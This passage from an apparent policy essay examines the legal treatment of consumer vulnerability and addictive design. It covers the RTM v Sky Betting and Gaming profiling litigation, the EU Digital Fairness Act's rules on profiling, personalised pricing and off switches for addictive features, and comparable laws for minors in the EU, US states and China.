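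They did not mean that everyone is equally vulnerable all the time. In later work, some of them distinguished a disposition to be vulnerable, which every user of a personalised service has, from vulnerability that has actually arisen. Someone with a shopping account has the disposition, while someone who gets a loan advert the evening after losing a job may actually be vulnerable. On this view, the law should stop treating vulnerability as an exception, and companies should have to show that their personalisation is fair. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued again in May, in *Digital Fairness Act*, that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement.

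The usual objection to treating every consumer as vulnerable is that the category would no longer identify who needs extra protection. The vulnerable-consumer rule is meant to make companies take extra care with groups such as children or people with dementia. If the rule covered everyone, a company couldn't tell from it where to take that extra care, and a regulator with a limited budget couldn't tell which cases to bring first. A law that assumed everyone was easily led could also end up banning offers that most adults understand.

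This is a good argument against using one label for everyone, but it doesn't rule out regulating companies' conduct directly. A rule against using signs of financial distress to time loan adverts would protect people without anyone first having to classify them as vulnerable. Proving a breach would be harder, because the company holds the data that would show whether its system responds to distress. Moving the burden of proof to the company helps with that, though it could also be hard on a small shop whose only personalisation is a list of recently viewed products.

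### A gambler and his data

One of the most detailed public accounts of a company profiling a vulnerable customer comes from a gambling lawsuit. A British man whom the courts call RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), an online betting company, over events between 2017 and early 2019, when he was a problem gambler. The case raised much the same question as the average-consumer standard, which is how far a company must allow for one customer's weakness, but it did not test that standard because RTM relied on data protection law.

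RTM asked SBG for the data it held on him and received more during the litigation. The records filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets, according to The Guardian. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports that SBG kept about 500 data points on each customer, including their favourite time of day to gamble, and updated them continuously.

The company used this data in "propensity models", which predicted what customers would do next. One estimated how likely somebody who bet before football matches was to start betting during them. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. The marketing team could then send offers to the people most likely to accept them, and feed their responses back into the analysis. A recommender system learns in a similar way, but it tracks minutes watched instead of money staked.

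The models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. SBG had rules for stopping marketing to people at risk, but his gambling never triggered them. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the trial judge found that SBG had set the spending thresholds too high for someone on his income to reach, even if he gambled every penny he could find. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. Heavy gambling raised RTM's predicted value whatever the reason for it, so the models could class him as high-value without identifying him as an addict.

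SBG's records show that he opted in to marketing on 26 July 2017. Emails offering free bets and prizes started two days later. The Guardian counts at least 1,389 of them in 2017 and 2018, or about 2.7 a day from the date they began. He engaged with 98% of them, according to *High Court Ruling on Sky Betting and Gaming* by the accountancy firm BDO, and the Guardian reports that he often deposited money as a direct result.

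How much the marketing cost him is much less clear. Reports put his losses at about £45,000 over ten years, but the emails he complained of covered only about 17 months. At a steady rate, he would have lost around £6,400 in that period. SCL's *High Court rules on targeting advertising to "recovering online gambling addict"* (2025) notes that he also gambled with other companies, though SBG was his main platform. Given his craving to gamble, he would have lost some of the money without any emails. His 98% response rate shows how closely he followed the offers, but not what he would have done without them. The best evidence would come from comparing customers who received the emails with similar customers whom the company had randomly left off its mailing lists. No court has yet decided how much of the loss the marketing caused.

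### Whose consent counts

SBG argued in its defence that RTM had agreed. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice, and in April 2018 he had ticked the boxes confirming he had read the new terms. He said he hadn't read the terms and would have ticked anything to make them go away.

In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice found in his favour. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) sets out her reasoning. She considered what he had understood and wanted, how freely he had chosen, and what evidence the company had of his consent. People can validly agree to terms they haven't read if ignoring them is a free choice. She decided that RTM's choice was not free enough, because it was bound up with his craving to gamble. His consent was therefore invalid, and SBG had acted unlawfully. She called the profiling "parasitic" in a narrower sense than headlines implied, meaning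 that it had no purpose apart from gathering the data and sending the marketing, and so had no separate legal basis.

The Court of Appeal overturned her decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something that signalled agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Those questions depend on what the company told its customers and on its general relationship with them, not on one customer's state of mind. SBG accepted that its early method of getting consent to cookies had been inadequate.

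Warby's main concern was that no company could comply with the trial judge's test, because however good its forms, some customers would always have a hidden addiction that undermined their consent. Alcohol sellers would face the same problem, as would any business whose customer might be acting under threat from somebody else without the business knowing. This is a practical form of the objection to universal vulnerability, since the company's duty would depend on facts it cannot discover.

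That argument is weaker for a company that can discover the facts. SBG had a detailed record of RTM's gambling. Both SBG and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, proposed that a customer's vulnerability should count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this as part of the test for consent, but he suggested that using someone's data could still be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that a disability or outside pressure had compromised their ability to choose. RTM had not argued his case that way, though he has other fairness claims that the courts have not settled.

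The appeal court also corrected the trial judge's finding that linked the emails to cookies, because there was no evidence for it. SBG built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Blocking every tracker in his browser would therefore have done little to protect the claimant, because the most revealing information was his own betting history.

The Court of Appeal said the case would have to return to the High Court, but RTM has since appealed to the UK Supreme Court (2026), which granted permission on 28 September.

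A second case also depended on what a company could know. In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, a gambler who died by suicide. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care. A lawyer interviewed in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) said the ruling narrows when a court can find that an operator knew about a customer's disorder. Together, the two rulings give companies less legal reason to look for the harm behind customers' spending, though they still have a commercial reason to predict that spending accurately.

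### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Parliament's briefing *Digital Fairness Act* notes that Parliament called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on the proposal, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

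The proposal is a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country, whereas each country has to write a directive into its own law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for choosing a regulation, because the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most widespread cross-border infringements.

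Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a "transactional decision". Consumer law covers practices that affect such decisions, but older cases mostly concerned purchases. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission had already interpreted the term in the 2005 directive to include continued use, but guidance doesn't bind courts. Under the new definition, a regulator could argue that a feed's infinite scroll distorted a person's decision to keep watching, without having to show that they bought anything.

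The new definition brings the extra hour of viewing within the law, but distortion would still have to be shown. The definition doesn't establish whether the feed weakened the person's control or just recommended better videos.

The proposal would also change the vulnerability test in Article 5(3). It keeps age and credulity, replaces "infirmity" with "disability", and adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Bereavement or a gambling disorder could qualify, but a bad night's sleep probably wouldn't. The test would therefore cover temporary vulnerability if it is serious, but leave out many of the passing weaknesses that Helberger and colleagues had in mind.

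These tests would not be needed for several practices, because Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new digital chapter unfair in itself. If a company failed to provide a required setting, a regulator could act without first proving how the average consumer, or a vulnerable one, would have behaved.

### Limits on profiling

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The EU's Digital Services Act already has similar rules for online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders.

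Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The ban would be directly relevant to a shop that charged someone more after inferring that they were desperate for a product.

These articles have obvious gaps when applied to RTM's case. He was an adult, so the advertising ban would protect him only if his betting history counted as sensitive data. He has argued that it did, because it revealed an addiction, but the courts haven't decided the point. The pricing rule would help only if a free bet counted as a personalised price, and then only if SBG, whose models had labelled him valuable, was reasonably certain that he was vulnerable.

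Under both articles, companies also don't have to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This is good for privacy, since few people would want every shop to check them for addiction or depression. But it also rewards companies for not finding out who is vulnerable. A better rule might have applied the duty to companies that already run detailed behavioural models, based on what those models could have revealed from data they already held.

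According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment was a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 doesn't include that ban. Regulators could still use the general unfairness test against such advertising, but they would have to prove its effect on consumers.

### An off switch for addictive features

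Article 17 would require platforms to let users switch off addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the recently proposed EU KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. If they pass, companies will find it harder to argue that no law had identified such features as a problem, which Morgan suggests they might argue under the Digital Services Act.

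The stricter options the Commission considered in early 2025 included disabling these features by default and banning especially harmful ones aimed at children, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. It rejected disabling the features by default for everyone.

There is a reasonable case for that decision. Many adults like autoplay when listening to music or following a series, and turning it off by default would make them all change a setting because some people overuse autoplay. Evidence on individual features is also thin, since published feed experiments haven't isolated the effects of autoplay or infinite scroll. Regulators also have to consider costs to businesses as well as consumer protection, as the think tank CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) had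 urged the Commission to do.

But the Commission's position is hard to reconcile with its July findings against Meta, in which it called for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default on Instagram and Facebook. The difference may be that those findings concern two very large services whose risks the Commission has studied, whereas the new law would cover many more. That could justify a stricter default for the largest platforms, but it doesn't necessarily justify a weaker one for all of them.

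Campaigners mainly object that an off switch leaves it to users to turn addictive features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues this in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, while welcoming much of the proposal. In February, EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) had called for fairness "by design and by default". In a policy brief for the DSA Observatory, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) called for the law to blacklist unacceptable addictive practices. The proposal has a blacklist for deceptive design, such as false claims that an item has nearly sold out, but relies on a switch for addictive features.

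The trials of optional tools partly support the campaigners. Most participants in *Digital Addiction* kept using limits after researchers guided them through setting some, but only about 5% of the people first surveyed already used a limiting app. TikTok's own time-limit tool barely changed teenagers' use, which also suggests that making a tool available isn't enough.

Suppose that switching off the features cuts a person's use by 15%, whoever does it. The results would depend heavily on the default:

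| Rule | Share with features off | Fall in average use |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in a settings menu | 5% | 0.75% |
| Everyone must choose at sign-up | 40% | 6% |
| Off by default, and 30% turn them on | 70% | 10.5% |

The first share is the figure for phone-limiting apps, and the others are invented. The option in the middle row deserves more attention than it gets. It would require every user to choose between the two versions, with neither selected in advance. People who like autoplay could keep it, and the rule would still reach many who would never open a settings menu.

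A switch for turning off addictive features could be worth having even if only 5% of people use it, provided they are the ones who most want to cut down. Most participants in *Digital Addiction* predicted their app use fairly accurately, which suggests that plenty of people know they could benefit. But someone who turns the feed off in the afternoon may turn it back on at midnight if that takes only two taps. A delay before restoring addictive features, like the wait some participants faced when extending their limits, would barely inconvenience users who are content with their use.

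The switch also has to stay off once a user turns it off. The Amsterdam court objected that Meta made people who chose a feed without profiling keep choosing it. An off switch that reset after every visit or update would cause the same problem, and one that also removed messages or other useful functions would penalise people for using it.

### Objections from academics and industry

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question whether it is coherent and would protect people effectively. They also call the proposal's title a misnomer because it mentions only digital fairness, although the law would also replace the general rules on unfair selling in ordinary shops. Legislators who focus on social media could therefore overlook changes that affect every trader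 in Europe.

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission's public consultation that the Digital Fairness Act is unnecessary because existing EU rules already deal with these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, by the Brussels think tank EPC. They are right that the rules would overlap, since the Digital Services Act already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and data protection law limits profiling.

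The overlap is incomplete, though, because that ban covers only online platforms, so a betting site or a shop that sells only its own goods can fall outside it. The ban also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. The objection is stronger for the largest video apps, which already face proceedings over the same features. A second set of duties might make the rules clearer or lead to years of argument about which law applies, depending on how carefully Parliament and governments draft the final text.

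Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents to the consultation wanted new binding rules. This is weak evidence of support among Europeans in general, because people choose whether to answer such consultations.

### What the harm costs

Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment estimates the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, known as the Fitness Check, had put the cost of unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The two figures measure different things, since the first covers harm that the proposal would prevent and includes the value of lost time.

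Including lost time makes such estimates depend heavily on judgment. If 200 million people each lost ten minutes a day, the total would be about 12 billion hours a year, worth €12 billion at €1 an hour or €61 billion at €5. The ten minutes and the hourly values don't come from the impact assessment, but any calculation of this kind has to make assumptions about both.

A wage would be the wrong value for time lost to excess use, because somebody who watches videos for an extra half-hour usually gets some pleasure from them and loses only the amount by which another activity would have been better. *Digital Addiction* puts that loss at well under a dollar for each excess hour. Individual losses vary widely around this average, so a person who buys nothing and loses a few minutes may be almost unharmed, while a gambler in RTM's position can lose thousands. The total of €13.7 billion supports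 the case for action on unfair practices as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from changing recommender systems.

### Rules for children and rules elsewhere

Other laws avoid some of the difficulty by protecting a group that is easier to define, usually minors, or by banning an outcome regardless of how the average person would respond.

| Law | Main relevant rules | Status |
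|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act | Addictive design and age checks for children | Proposed in autumn 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities and is likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Parental consent for minors' personalised feeds and overnight notifications | Signed in June 2024; starts 180 days after final rules |
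| California's SB 976 | Similar, with limits on notifications in school hours too | Signed in September 2024; an appeal court let most of it stand in 2025 |
| China's algorithm rules | Ban algorithms that induce addiction; require a way to turn off personalised recommendations | In force since March 2022 |

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act depend on each other. The Digital Fairness Act has special rules for minors. For example, in-app currencies must be off by default until a parent approves. But it leaves how companies should establish a user's age to the KIDS Act. If that proposal stalls, a company could more easily say that it wasn't reasonably certain which users were children.

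The AI Act's ban covers people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Grief and tiredness are not listed grounds. A company can break the ban without intending to exploit anyone if its system materially distorts these people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that uses AI to tailor unpredictable rewards to individual children and encourage compulsive play. An ordinary feed that makes most users lose a little sleep would be much harder to bring under the ban.

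New York and California define an addictive feed mainly by its use of information about the user to choose or order posts. Without a parent's consent, a minor can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that a particular child is dependent. But it also covers good recommendations, so without that consent a teenager would lose personalised suggestions for maths lessons as well as for quarrels.

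New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025. California's law initially applies to users a company knows are minors, and from January 2027 companies are supposed to establish users' ages. NetChoice, an industry group, challenged the California law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court rejected most of the challenge but blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

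The closest evidence on what these laws might achieve is the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The feeds reduced use of both platforms, but the participants were adults who could move to other apps. A law that changed every large platform at once would leave teenagers fewer personalised feeds to switch to, so it might reduce total use more, though it might also lead some to lie about their age.

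China has required an off switch for personalised recommendations for more than four years. If Chinese companies released figures on how many people use it, and whether those people spend less time on their phones, the figures would be a direct guide to what Article 17 could achieve. The better-known evidence from China concerns a stricter policy, introduced in 2019, that limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming had become less common afterwards. Their data did not identify which players were minors, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Some children may also have borrowed an adult's account, which would be just as easy on a video app.
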